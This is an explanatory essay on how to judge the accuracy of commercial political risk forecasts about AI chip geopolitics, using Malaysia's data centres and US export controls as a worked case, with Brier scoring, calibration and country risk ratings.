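# How reliable is commercial political risk analysis for forecasting AI geopolitics?

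## What is being forecast, and how accuracy is measured

Political risk analysis is the study of how government decisions, and conflicts within and between states, affect businesses and investments. Firms such as Eurasia Group, RANE (the owner of Stratfor) and the PRS Group sell it to companies, banks and investors. Since 2022, when the United States cut off direct sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, many of these clients' questions have been about AI geopolitics, meaning the dealings between states over AI and the chips, data centres and materials it needs. Clients want to know what governments will do next. Measuring how reliable the forecasts are requires comparing them with what happened, over many cases and by a rule fixed in advance.

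### The buyer's problem

Malaysia illustrates what a buyer of political risk analysis needs. Investors have put nearly US$100 billion into its data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the country approved 86 data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, about 35% of all the investment it approved, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The centres that serve AI customers depend largely on American chips, above all Nvidia's. Those chips fall under US export controls, which ban the export of certain goods or technology or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia,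 with an exclusion for users headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Lenders reacted to the rule before it took effect. Six days beforehand, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers estimated about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects could struggle to get funding if they rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules.

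Suppose a European company must decide in December 2026 whether to build there. Using invented figures, building gains the company $300 million if its chips arrive on time and loses it $700 million if they do not. It breaks even on average when the probability of getting the chips on time is 70%, since 0.7 × 300 equals 0.3 × 700. If a consultant calls the licence "likely", the company still does not know whether to build, because some readers will take "likely" to mean 60% and others 85%, and the two readings lead to opposite decisions.

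Three kinds of events affect the company's bet. Moves in the AI competition between the United States and China, such as a Chinese laboratory closing the gap with its American rivals, affect how much computing power Chinese customers want to rent abroad and how hard Washington tries to stop them. Changes in export controls determine which chips may enter Malaysia, for whom, and on what terms. Alliance realignments, in which countries change which power they side with, affect whether Washington keeps treating Malaysia as a risk or starts treating it as a partner.

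Malaysia's position is hard to read. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China supplied about 38 billion. The trade minister has told data centre operators to comply with the American rules, but also complained that Malaysia cannot enforce them without records of who buys the chips. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the government has asked Washington for the importers' names.

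### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and ranked lists

To be scored, a forecast must state how likely a specific event is to happen by a specific date. "There is a 30% chance that BIS will drop the licence requirement for Malaysia by 31 December 2027" meets this standard, because on 1 January 2028 anyone can look up whether BIS did so and score the forecast. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) applies it to any statement about a future occurrence, including "The peace process will likely break down." Someone would have to add a probability and a date to that sentence before it could be scored.

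A scenario describes one possible future without giving it a probability. The oil company Shell publishes a well-known series. In a cautionary note to *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios*, Shell tells investors that its scenarios are not forecasts and are meant to make managers consider "even events that may only be remotely possible". A scenario in which the US government bans all AI chip sales to Southeast Asia might be very useful to the company in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres. The scenario would not be wrong if the ban never came, because it didn't include an estimate of how likely the ban was.

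Warnings are harder to classify. They point to a possible harm early enough for someone to prevent it, and intelligence analysts have given Lehner and colleagues two reasons for not scoring them. First, if analysts wait until they are confident, the warning comes too late to be useful. Second, a successful warning may prevent the event it predicted. If Malaysia tightens its customs checks because a consultant predicted American sanctions, and the sanctions then do not come, a simple tally would count the consultant as wrong. Both reasons are fair for any single warning, but they are weaker when the warning includes a probability and a condition, such as "a 60% chance of new sanctions by June if Malaysia leaves its checks as they are". Even then, a scorer must leave out the cases in which the condition was not met.

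Some firms publish ranked lists of risks. The best known, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks of 2026* (2026), is described as an "annual forecast" of the political risks "most likely to play out" during the year, and it ranks "US political revolution" first. The ranking doesn't give a probability, so the top risk could have a 90% chance or a 35% chance, and the heading doesn't define what would count as a revolution. *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, from the firm's media arm, GZERO Media, goes through the previous year's hits and misses, starting with the claim that a lack of international leadership would get "a lot worse" in 2025. Without a measure of leadership and a threshold for "a lot", the verdict depends on the judgement of the firm that made the claim.

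### Resolution criteria and base rates

Resolution criteria are the written terms for deciding whether a forecast event happened. They matter in this field because governments act in stages. In an announcement dated 15 November, BIS (2026) wrote that it had released the November 2026 rule "today". The rule went on file for public inspection on 16 November. It appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and took effect on 19 November. The question "Will BIS issue the rule by 17 November?" would therefore have two defensible answers.

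The gap can last much longer than four days. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. If a consultant had said in early 2025 that Washington would "scrap the rule within a year", a client could judge the forecast right because of the May announcement, or wrong because the rule was still legally in place a year later.

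Good criteria therefore name a document and a date. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, labelled as a final rule and with a docket number, which leaves little room for dispute about whether and when it came out. By contrast, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Malaysia was "considering" a law to monitor how data centres use high-performance chips, and "considering" is too vague to score. A scorable question would be whether the Malaysian parliament will pass, by a given day, a bill that lets the government inspect data centres' use of such chips.

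The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. To use invented figures, if BIS had tightened its chip rules in eight of the last ten half-years, the base rate for another tightening in the next half-year would be 80%. The rate depends on which kind of event the forecaster chooses to count. The November 2026 rule fits both "new controls on AI chips", which may have a high base rate, and "new controls aimed at Malaysia", which may have one close to zero.

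### Scoring three sources

Once a forecast has a number and an outcome, the arithmetic is short. The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages the squares over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score averages the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The mean absolute error averages the same gaps without squaring them, so the 70% forecast scores 0.30 or 0.70.

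In this made-up example, three firms answer the same five questions about chip rules. Each question is whether BIS will publish a particular rule in the Federal Register by the end of the year. The numerical firm gives a probability for each. The base-rate firm found that 40% of similar questions from earlier years ended in "yes", so it answers 40% every time. The verbal firm answers in prose.

| Will BIS publish a rule that... | Outcome | Numerical firm | Squared gap | Base-rate firm | Squared gap | Verbal firm |
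|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requires licences for one more country? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 | "likely" |
| drops the licence requirement for Malaysia? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 | "unlikely" |
| blacklists another Malaysian company? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 | "a fair chance" |
| extends the controls to weaker chips? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 | "might" |
| requires location tracking in exported chips? | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 | "might" |
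| **Brier score** | | | **0.158** | | **0.240** | **?** |

The numerical firm is more accurate than the base-rate firm, despite a bad miss on location tracking that accounts for more than half of its total penalty. Its mean absolute error is 0.34, against 0.48 for the base-rate firm. A common measure of the advantage is the Brier skill score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* presents as a comparison of one forecaster with a reference. Here it is 1 − 0.158/0.240, or about 0.34, which means the numerical firm's Brier score is roughly a third lower than the base-rate firm's.

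The two measures agree in this case, but they reward different behaviour. A fourth firm that answered 0% to everything would have a mean absolute error of 0.40, better than the base-rate firm's 0.48, even though it had ruled out two things that then happened. Its Brier score would also be 0.40, far worse than the base-rate firm's 0.24. The rankings differ because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an absolute error of 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. Their expected Brier score is 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, explains why a score equal to the probability given to the true outcome, which is one minus the absolute error, fails this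 test. The Brier score is proper, and so is a score equal to the logarithm of that probability.

The verbal firm can't be scored until someone settles the event and the date, if the prose left them open, and assigns probabilities to the words. A generous reader who takes "likely" as 85%, "unlikely" as 10%, "a fair chance" as 65% and "might" as 20% gives the firm a Brier score of 0.05, the best of the firms compared. A reader who takes the same words as 60%, 35%, 30% and 50% gives it 0.25, slightly worse than the base-rate firm. Neither reading is absurd. Lehner and colleagues suspect that authors choose between such readings in good faith once the outcome is known, remembering "may occur" as "probable" if the event happened and as "improbable" if it did not.

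One remedy is a fixed scale, such as the seven standard expressions, from "remote" to "almost certainly", that US intelligence agencies have published. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) suggests spacing them evenly from 0 to 100% and using the middle of each band, so that "likely" becomes about 65%. That would convert only two of the verbal firm's five answers, because "a fair chance" and "might" are not on the scale. The alternative is to have several independent readers put a number on each statement and average their numbers, which gives an inferred probability.

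The last decision is who judges the outcome. Lehner and colleagues examined a 2007 US intelligence estimate that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers largely agreed on the implied probability, putting it between 70 and 85%. One expert, who had not seen the forecast, judged the event as stated definitely false, while a second could not answer because nobody had defined "major driver". The missing resolution criteria could not be supplied afterwards.

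### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a firm is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely happen. The base-rate firm is perfectly calibrated because it gave each of the five events a 40% chance, and two of them happened.

The base-rate firm was also of little help, because it gave the same answer on Malaysia's licence requirement as on location tracking, so a client learned nothing about which rule to prepare for. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a meteorologist who predicts a 10% chance of rain every day in a region where it rains every tenth day. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The numerical firm gave an average probability of 70% to the two events that happened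 and about 37% to the three that did not. The base-rate firm's average was 40% for both groups.

The Brier score takes in both qualities. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way to split it:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of a "base rate judge", who always reports the share of events that occurred. For yes-or-no questions, it equals the share of events that occurred times the share that did not, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The base-rate firm adds no miscalibration and subtracts no discrimination, so its score is exactly 0.24. A paid analyst ought to beat that score, but an overconfident one can easily fail to.

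Five questions are far too few to judge any real firm. If BIS had required location tracking, the numerical firm's score would have dropped from 0.158 to 0.078 with no change in its skill. Some analysts object that more questions would not help, because every political question is unique. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the aim is to measure the analyst, not the probability of any one event, and that unique questions are the ones on which clients have to rely on judgement. Their reply seems right, provided the firms being compared answered similar questions.

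Forecasters have often answered different questions, and then their Brier scores are a poor guide to who is better. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the best possible forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace gets about 0.07, because aces are rare. Similarly, a firm that mostly answers questions like "Will the United States lift all its chip controls this year?" will look much better than one that forecasts close calls.

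Timing also affects accuracy, since most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. In a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, competitors updated their probabilities daily, whereas a yearly report gives its forecasts once, in January. As Merkle and Hartman describe, the tournament's organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions, so that a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

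Some tournaments use a Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, because they add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". In an example from *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a 75% forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 on this scale and 0.0625 on the scale from 0 to 1. The numerical firm's 0.158 would be 0.316 on the scale from 0 to 2, and constant forecasts of 50% would score 0.5 instead of 0.25.

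## How political risk firms produce and sell their judgements

At about 6 p.m. on Friday 27 February 2026, the Washington consultancy WestExec Advisors told its clients, which include large banks, that there was a 65% probability of military action against Iran that weekend. American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader the next day. Anyone can score the forecast because it gave a probability, an event and a deadline. One measure is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. WestExec's forecast scored 0.12, and would have scored 0.42 if there had been no military action that weekend. Political risk firms seldom publish forecasts that precise because of how they gather information, how they settle on a view and what their clients pay for.

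### From source to client

WestExec had no access to American war plans, but its executives sensed growing frustration among people close to the nuclear talks between Washington and Tehran, as Gillison, Chavez-Dreyfuss and Price reported for Reuters. They also saw a Friday visit to Washington by the foreign minister of Oman, which was mediating, as a last attempt to save the talks. Other consultancies worked from public information. The head of the Chertoff Group, a former CIA officer, pointed to the arrival of an American aircraft carrier in Israel that morning. TDI, another adviser, had told its clients which "trip wires" to watch, and one of the last was the departure of some US embassy staff from the region. The consultants were right to discount Omani mediators' statements that the talks had made progress and would resume.

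Political risk firms typically draw on local experts, human sources, open-source monitoring and former officials. Eurasia Group advertises experts working in more than a hundred countries. Stratfor combines open-source monitoring with a network of human sources, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Former officials bring contacts and an understanding of how governments work. WestExec's founders, for example, include Antony Blinken, who later became Secretary of State.

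One good forecast proves little, and the public knows about this one only because WestExec's managing partner described it to reporters after the strikes. A consultant who had put the chance of strikes at 65% before a weekend when none happened would have had little reason to mention it.

A more basic limit on government contacts is that officials may not know what their president will decide. When an interviewer asked Donald Trump in March 2026 how his cabinet handled decisions such as Iran, he said that its members speak their minds, and added, "I convince them all to, let's do it my way." USC Dornsife quotes the exchange as a sign of how casually the administration treats national security. The Diplomat (2025) described policy agencies as often reacting to the president instead of guiding him, and export controls as short-term bargaining chips. A former official with friends at BIS might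 learn from them that its staff have drafted a new chip rule, but not whether the president will trade the rule away in his next talks with Beijing. Contacts are probably most useful in the last days before a military strike, when ships and diplomats have to move, whereas an export rule gives fewer visible signs.

### Stratfor's reasoning from constraints

Stratfor tries to depend less on what leaders say or intend. Its *The Intelligence Method* calls the approach "tactical deconstruction and constraints-based analysis". The approach assumes that geography, economics and technology rule out most of what a leader might want to do, as the writer Robert Kaplan (2014) explained in *On Forecasting* while working with the firm. If analysts can work out what is impossible or impractical, they have fewer outcomes to choose from.

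Geopolitical Futures, which George Friedman founded after Stratfor, gives the fullest account of the steps in *Understanding Our Geopolitical Model* (2021). In this account, analysts begin with a country's imperatives, the things it must do to survive and prosper, and its constraints, the things it cannot do. They then write a "net assessment", a term borrowed from the Pentagon, which describes how these forces stand in one country or region at one moment. They use the net assessments to derive forecasts for the coming year and the next 25 years. Stratfor forecasts the decade, the year and the quarter. Its analysts use each quarterly forecast to adjust the annual one, and both to adjust the forecast for the decade, according to Harnagel (2017), who described the process for the firm's readers.

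An analyst applying the method to chips might start from China's need for computing power and its reliance on foreign chipmaking equipment. The net assessment might be that Washington has leverage and strong reasons to keep it, and the annual forecast might be that export controls will continue. That forecast could be right for years, but the company in Johor could not use it to determine whether a licence rule would extend to Malaysia in November 2026.

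Kaplan acknowledged this weakness. He estimated that roughly half of reality consists of unpredictable events involving individuals. He recalled that some in Washington expected George W. Bush to appoint the cautious Dan Coats as defence secretary in 2001. Bush chose Donald Rumsfeld instead, and Kaplan thinks the Iraq War might not have happened under Coats. Geopolitical Futures gives individuals less weight, and holds that even a change of government leader seldom matters much to the broad shifts it studies. Those shifts are on a much larger scale than the concerns of a company waiting for an export licence.

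Constraints can also loosen. In 2014 Kaplan credited Stratfor with understanding why Israel had not attacked Iran. He attributed this to geography and insufficient military capabilities, but warned that "tomorrow is another day". Israel and Iran struck each other directly in 2024, as GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* recounts, and Israel joined the American strikes in 2026. The constraint had held for a decade, and the method gives no way to predict when one will loosen.

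Because each forecast builds on others, errors can spread. Harnagel acknowledged that the firm's interlocking work "opens us up to compounding errors". Suppose a quarterly forecast holds only if three earlier judgements are all correct, and each independently has an 80% chance of being correct. The chance that all three are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who feels fairly sure of each judgement can easily write that something "will" happen when the odds are close to even.

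Simplification is another source of error. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Rodger Baker (2024), who heads the Stratfor centre at RANE, wrote that analysts have to "oversimplify" the world to see patterns in it, and that they tend to seize on the first historical analogy that seems to fit. His example is treating the rivalry between the United States and China as a second Cold War. He recommends structured techniques that make analysts state their assumptions and face challenges from colleagues.

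He also argues that, beyond the short term, a straight continuation of present trends is usually the least likely future. *Reading tarot on K Street*, a 2009 review of three forecasting books by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported that most forecasters in his competitions could not beat simple algorithms that predict "more of the same". Both may be right, because something will probably break the trend over a decade, but any particular break an analyst names may still be less likely than continuity. Tetlock's result is the more useful guide to most commercial forecasts, which look about a year ahead.

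### Eurasia Group's ten risks and its red herrings

Each January, Eurasia Group publishes *Top Risks*, a ranked list with a short essay on each entry. The firm's president, Ian Bremmer, and its chairman signed the latest edition (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2026). According to AlterNet, Bremmer has said that they rank the entries by "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether". Leaving imminence aside, a risk with a 20% chance of doing 10 units of damage (an expected 2 units) would rank above one with an 80% chance of doing 2 units (an expected 1.6), although it is only a quarter as likely.

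A list of "red herrings" follows the ten risks. These are popular fears that the authors consider unlikely to cause serious trouble during the year. The 2026 list included an escalating American tariff war, conflict between the United States and China, and deglobalisation.

The essays vary in how easily a reader could score their forecasts. Bremmer and Kupchan called the Republicans "likely" to lose the House of Representatives in November 2026 and the Democrats "unlikely" to win the Senate. Both forecasts have a date and a clear outcome, and lack only a numerical probability. They think the top risk, Trump's "political revolution", is "more likely to fail than succeed", but they expect its outcome to stay "genuinely indeterminate for years", so a reader could not declare them wrong on any given date. The forecast for the tenth risk, the use of water as a weapon, is even harder to prove wrong.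 Eurasia Group says in its summary that there may be no single crisis in 2026 but that water will worsen the next shock whenever it comes, which no event in 2026 could contradict.

RANE's forecasts have similar trouble with verbal probabilities. RANE's *The 2026 Annual Forecast Summary* predicts that the White House will "likely" preserve its trade deal with China, while flare-ups over American technology export restrictions "remain likely". Without a definition of a flare-up, this forecast would fit both a calm year and a tense one. The firm has known about the problem since 2016, when Stratfor's *The Numeric Problem* discussed how its analysts could convey their level of confidence to readers. In 2018, Stratfor worked with Good Judgment, a company that sells numerical forecasts, on the future of European integration, according to an episode description (Stratfor, 2018).

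Favouring striking stories also makes forecasts less accurate. "AI eats its users", the eighth risk for 2026, is a memorable title for a chain of claims: investors will press AI companies to justify their valuations, several leading companies will respond with extractive business models, and those models will threaten social and political stability. Each added claim makes the story more vivid but reduces the chance that all of it will come true. Bold forecasts are also easier to put in a headline. Tetlock found that experts who reason from one big idea make bolder forecasts than colleagues who draw on many theories and, despite occasional spectacular successes, are right less often.

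### One house view

Clients expect the same answer from a firm's London and New York offices, so firms try to agree on a house view. Kaplan says Stratfor's analysts play devil's advocate with each other, but subscribers receive a single narrative. Averaging the analysts' probabilities would usually be more accurate than choosing one analyst's estimate.

Suppose four analysts put the chance of a new chip rule at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their average is 60%. If the rule appears, the analysts' squared gaps average 0.21, while the squared gap of the 60% forecast is 0.16. If the rule does not appear, the figures are 0.41 and 0.36. The gain is 0.05 either way, because it always equals the variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean:

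squared gap of the average = average of the squared gaps − variance of the forecasts

The average therefore never does worse than an analyst picked at random, and does better whenever the analysts disagree. A firm could still beat the average if it knew which analyst to trust. But if it adopts the 90% view because the most senior person holds it, and the true chance is 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the average. The client also never learns that the firm's own experts ranged from 30% to 90%.

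Buying reports from several firms may not restore the missing variety. In *Manufacturing Risk*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Gomart and Pont (2025) argue that banks, specialised firms and consultancies share a "doxa", or set of assumptions, above all that globalisation will survive the current turbulence. They think the resulting analysis serves less to predict disruptions than to build agreement on where to invest. If they are right, three reports that reach the same conclusion are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

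### A growing market, and what it sells on AI

Investors and consultants say in BNN Bloomberg's *Geopolitical analysis on the rise for investors as risks multiply* (2026) that demand for geopolitical analysis has climbed steadily since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lazard's asset management arm opened a geopolitical advisory unit in 2022, Goldman Sachs followed in 2023 and JPMorgan in 2025. Bank of America and Deutsche Bank have also built units, according to Gillison and colleagues. The head of Boston Consulting Group's geopolitics centre counted 235 meetings with executives and board members in 18 months. Signum Global Advisors, a smaller consultancy, increased its number of partners by 25% in 2025. For *From Niche Market to Core Function*, Sottilotta (2025) surveyed the websites of more than twenty consultancies and interviewed people in the industry. She describes companies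 that strengthen their own political expertise while also buying more from outside. Lobbying firms in Washington have also found many new clients among embassies trying to understand Trump, Elliott reported in *The Hottest Job in DC*.

Most of this evidence comes from people who sell the advice. One of the few hard figures is the $40 million that Dow Jones paid in 2025 for two established firms, Oxford Analytica and Dragonfly Intelligence. The price was modest compared with the revenue of the division they joined, which sells risk and compliance data and took in nearly $300 million in its 2024 fiscal year. Gomart and Pont cite Kenneth Jacobs, the former chief executive of Lazard, as saying that geopolitical advice would never become a market of several hundred million dollars, and the price gives his view some support.

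Firms mostly sell analysis of AI and chips as part of broader packages. RANE (2026) told clients that US-China rivalry and the rapid construction of data centres would keep supplies of critical minerals and memory chips at risk. Its separate list of extreme risks includes a collapse of the AI investment bubble and a political backlash against AI. Eurasia Group's second risk for 2026 concerns the electricity that AI needs. Dow Jones owns WorldECR, a news and data service on export controls. The consultancy FTI Consulting advises banks to design scenarios around triggers such as an export restriction and then estimate the effect on growth, credit and currencies. After the strikes on Iran, investors asked their advisers how the war would affect semiconductor manufacturing.

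### What clients reward

Eurasia Group describes its relationship with clients as "deep, enduring, and profitable". Its *Political risk advisory* says that unfettered access to its analysts, by phone, email, video or in person, is what distinguishes the service. A client who enjoys those conversations may renew the contract whether or not the forecasts come true. Firms also sell access to places and people. When Signum offered investors a trip to Venezuela in March 2026, 60 clients applied for 20 places.

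Publicity brings in clients, and firms also sell it as a service. Eurasia Group offers to help companies plan how to talk about an issue, and then to "create the conversation" through its analysts, events and media company. It advertises this service with measures of attention, such as a newsletter open rate of 43%. The firm also says it is committed to analysis free of private interests. Even if its analysts live up to that, the firm earns money from attention, which gives it a reason to prefer forecasts that people will talk about.

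Clients could correct these incentives by checking how often firms' forecasts prove right, but many have little reason to. Marino and Rodban, in *Clickbait and Charts to Nowhere*, wrote that companies mostly seek political risk analysis after they have made a decision, to satisfy a compliance requirement. Such a buyer wants a report from a prestigious firm. Marino and Rodban offer no data, and Rodban sells clients simulations as an alternative. Still, their account would explain why so few buyers demand a track record.

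A casual track record would mislead clients anyway. Tetlock notes that if enough pundits make enough predictions, a few will look brilliant by chance. If 100 consultants each guess the outcome of five events with even odds, about three will get all five right, and they can present that record to new clients as evidence of skill.

### Preparation instead of prediction

The industry reasonably replies that clients are buying preparation, context and speed, and that a risk can be well worth preparing for even if it will probably not happen. Eurasia Group says *Top Risks* helps companies "prepare for and respond to" events. Jacobs called the service "a form of dialogue". Kaplan promised only to make readers "somewhat less surprised". During the Iran war, clients put specific questions to Lazard's advisers around the clock, and a sound answer within an hour was probably more useful to them than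 a better one the following week.

A simple calculation supports this answer. Suppose the company in Johor can pay $10 million for an option on a second site in another country, which would save it $200 million if Washington refused its licence. On average, the option pays for itself once the chance of refusal exceeds 5%. At 10% it is a good purchase, even though there is a 90% chance that the company will never use it. If a consultant lists ten unrelated risks, each with a 10% chance of occurring that year, there is about a 35% chance that none of them will occur, and a client would be mistaken to call the list a failure on that basis.

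On 1 March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, Iranian drones hit three data centres of an American cloud company, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Banking apps and payment platforms failed. None of the ten headings in *Top Risks* named Iran or the Gulf, and in their introduction, Bremmer and Kupchan counted the Gulf states among those coping well with an unpredictable America. RANE had put an uncontainable conflict between Israel and Iran on its separate list of "high-impact, low-probability" risks. A client who had used that list to plan for the loss of a Gulf data centre would have benefited, even though RANE had not expected the event. No public record shows whether any client did so.

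But preparation also depends on probabilities. If the chance that Washington refuses the licence is 2% instead of 10%, the $10 million option saves only $4 million on average, so the company should not buy it. No one can prepare for everything, so a consultant who lists ten risks and leaves out hundreds has judged which are likely enough to matter. That judgement can be scored over time. If a firm names 100 risks in ten years and treats each as a 10% chance, about ten should occur. If only one did, or forty did, that would show that the firm is poor at judging likelihood. The defence does not cover the red herrings at all, because they tell clients what they can safely stop preparing for. A company that cancels its plans for a clash between the United States and China on that advice is relying on a prediction.

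The firms market their work as prediction as well as preparation. Eurasia Group announced the 2026 list as "predictions". RANE's chief operating officer calls accurate forecasting "critical". Stratfor says it was founded on the principle that transformative world events "are in fact predictable", and Stratfor (2019) called its approach "accurate and repeatable". A good briefing can be worth its price even if these claims are false, but a firm that claims to foresee events has to show how often it has done so.

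## Country risk ratings and formal models

Country ratings are easier to test than written analysis, because rating firms publish numbers in the same form for many countries over many years. Researchers have compared these numbers with insurance claims, news reports, bond prices and revolutions. On average, ratings distinguish safer countries from riskier ones. They are much worse at predicting when trouble will start, and they barely cover the decisions that determine who gets AI chips.

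### How a rating adds up

The best-studied rating is the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG). The editors of a financial newsletter created it in 1980, and the PRS Group took it over in 1992. Under the rules in PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology*, a country can earn up to 100 points for political risk, 50 for financial risk and 50 for economic risk. More points mean less risk. An overall score combines the three:

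composite rating = 0.5 × (political + financial + economic)

ICRG uses fixed scales to convert statistics into financial and economic points. Inflation of between 2 and 2.9% a year, for example, earns 9.5 points out of 10. The political points depend on the judgement of ICRG's editors, who work through a set list of questions for each country. PRS Group calls the result a "subjective analysis of the available information". The editors score twelve components, and each of the five largest has three parts worth up to four points each.

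The following table works through Malaysia's political rating with invented scores.

| Component | Maximum | Malaysia (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Government stability | 12 | 7 |
| Socioeconomic conditions | 12 | 8.5 |
| Investment profile (contracts, profits, payments) | 12 | 9 |
| Internal conflict | 12 | 9.5 |
| External conflict | 12 | 10 |
| Corruption | 6 | 3 |
| Military in politics | 6 | 5 |
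| Religious tensions | 6 | 4 |
| Law and order | 6 | 4 |
| Ethnic tensions | 6 | 4 |
| Democratic accountability | 6 | 4 |
| Bureaucracy quality | 4 | 3 |
| **Political rating** | **100** | **71** |

A political rating from 70 to 79.9 means "low risk". If Malaysia also had 40 financial and 39 economic points, its composite rating would be 0.5 × (71 + 40 + 39), or 75, which is also low risk.

ICRG counts trade restrictions and sanctions under "foreign pressures", which is part of its external conflict score. If the editors responded to the American licence rule of November 2026 by cutting that part from 3 points to 2, Malaysia's political rating would fall to 70 and its composite to 74.5. Malaysia would stay in the low-risk band on both scales, even though lenders had pulled back from its data centres. Even a cut to 0 would take only 1.5 points off the composite.

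ICRG also includes best-case and worst-case forecasts of each country's rating one and five years ahead. PRS Group describes these as "reasonably possible" outcomes and gives no probability for either, so they are closer to scenarios than forecasts. Researchers have therefore tested the current ratings, by checking whether countries with low scores later had more trouble.

### Tests against losses and news

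Howell and Chaddick made the pioneering test of country risk ratings in 1994. According to Sottilotta's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Concept and Measurement of Political Risk*, they gave 36 countries a loss score from 0 to 10 for the years 1987 to 1992. They based the scores mainly on payments by the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency that insured American companies against expropriation, war damage, civil strife and currencies they could not convert. They added losses from news and company reports. Then they compared the scores with three sets of ratings. PRS Group's ratings tracked the losses most closely, followed by those of the rating firm BERI and then The Economist's.

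That ranking is weak evidence for PRS Group today. The sample was small and covered only American companies' losses. When Nel repeated the exercise for 1994 to 2004 with a somewhat different design and set of countries, the results diverged. The failed replication matters more because Howell also wrote an introduction to PRS Group's *PRS Methodology* (2014), though that does not show that he had any tie to the firm in 1994.

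Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues (2014), in *Political risk spreads*, took the first OPIC claim from 1984 onwards from each of 20 countries that ICRG covered. For each of the 48 months before the event behind the claim, they calculated the difference between the country's political rating and the average for all emerging markets, then averaged these differences across the 20 countries. The countries' ratings started below average and fell further as the event approached.

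This design cannot measure how often ratings give false alarms, because it starts from countries where something went wrong. In an invented example, 20 of 100 countries suffer an insured loss. Ratings fell beforehand in 15 of those 20, but also in 40 of the other 80. Of the 55 countries with falling ratings, 15 had a loss, or 27%, compared with 20% of all countries, so an investor would have learned very little from a falling rating.

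Bekaert and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by including quiet years as well as bad ones. For 43 countries between 1987 and 2011, they calculated the share of each year's news stories about a country that mentioned events such as seized assets, attacks on companies or war. They then checked whether the previous year's rating predicted that share. The rating explained 21% of the variation for government actions, 30% for harm to companies and 34% for wars and unrest.

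Much of this success arises because troubled countries tend to stay troubled. When the researchers corrected for the link between one year's news and the next, the ratings still had a statistically significant effect, but the shares explained dropped to 1%, 2% and 5%. Most of the information in the ratings was therefore already available in the previous year's news. This correction is the closest these studies come to comparing the ratings with a simple base rate.

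Bekaert and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They compare ICRG to a bond rating, which correctly predicts that a portfolio of junk bonds will have more defaults than a portfolio of safe ones, but not which junk bond will default. This information is useful to a bank with loans in 60 countries, but less useful to the company in Johor, which is making a single investment.

### What bond and share prices add

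The same study contains a widely cited estimate that political risk accounts for about a third of sovereign spreads. A sovereign spread is the extra interest that a government pays on its dollar bonds compared with the US Treasury. Bekaert and colleagues explained spreads with a regression:

spread = constant + global conditions + local economy + features of the bonds + political rating + error

They multiplied the actual spread by the share of the predicted spread that came from the political rating. The median share was 32%, but shares ranged from 12% at the tenth percentile to 97% at the ninetieth. For China in December 2009, the share was 52% of a spread of 64 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 34 basis points.

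An analyst can convert such a number into a probability. If a political event with yearly probability p would wipe out an investment, the investor needs an extra return of p/(1 − p) to break even. A 10% chance requires an extra 11.1%. China's 34 basis points imply a chance of about 0.34% a year, or one in 300.

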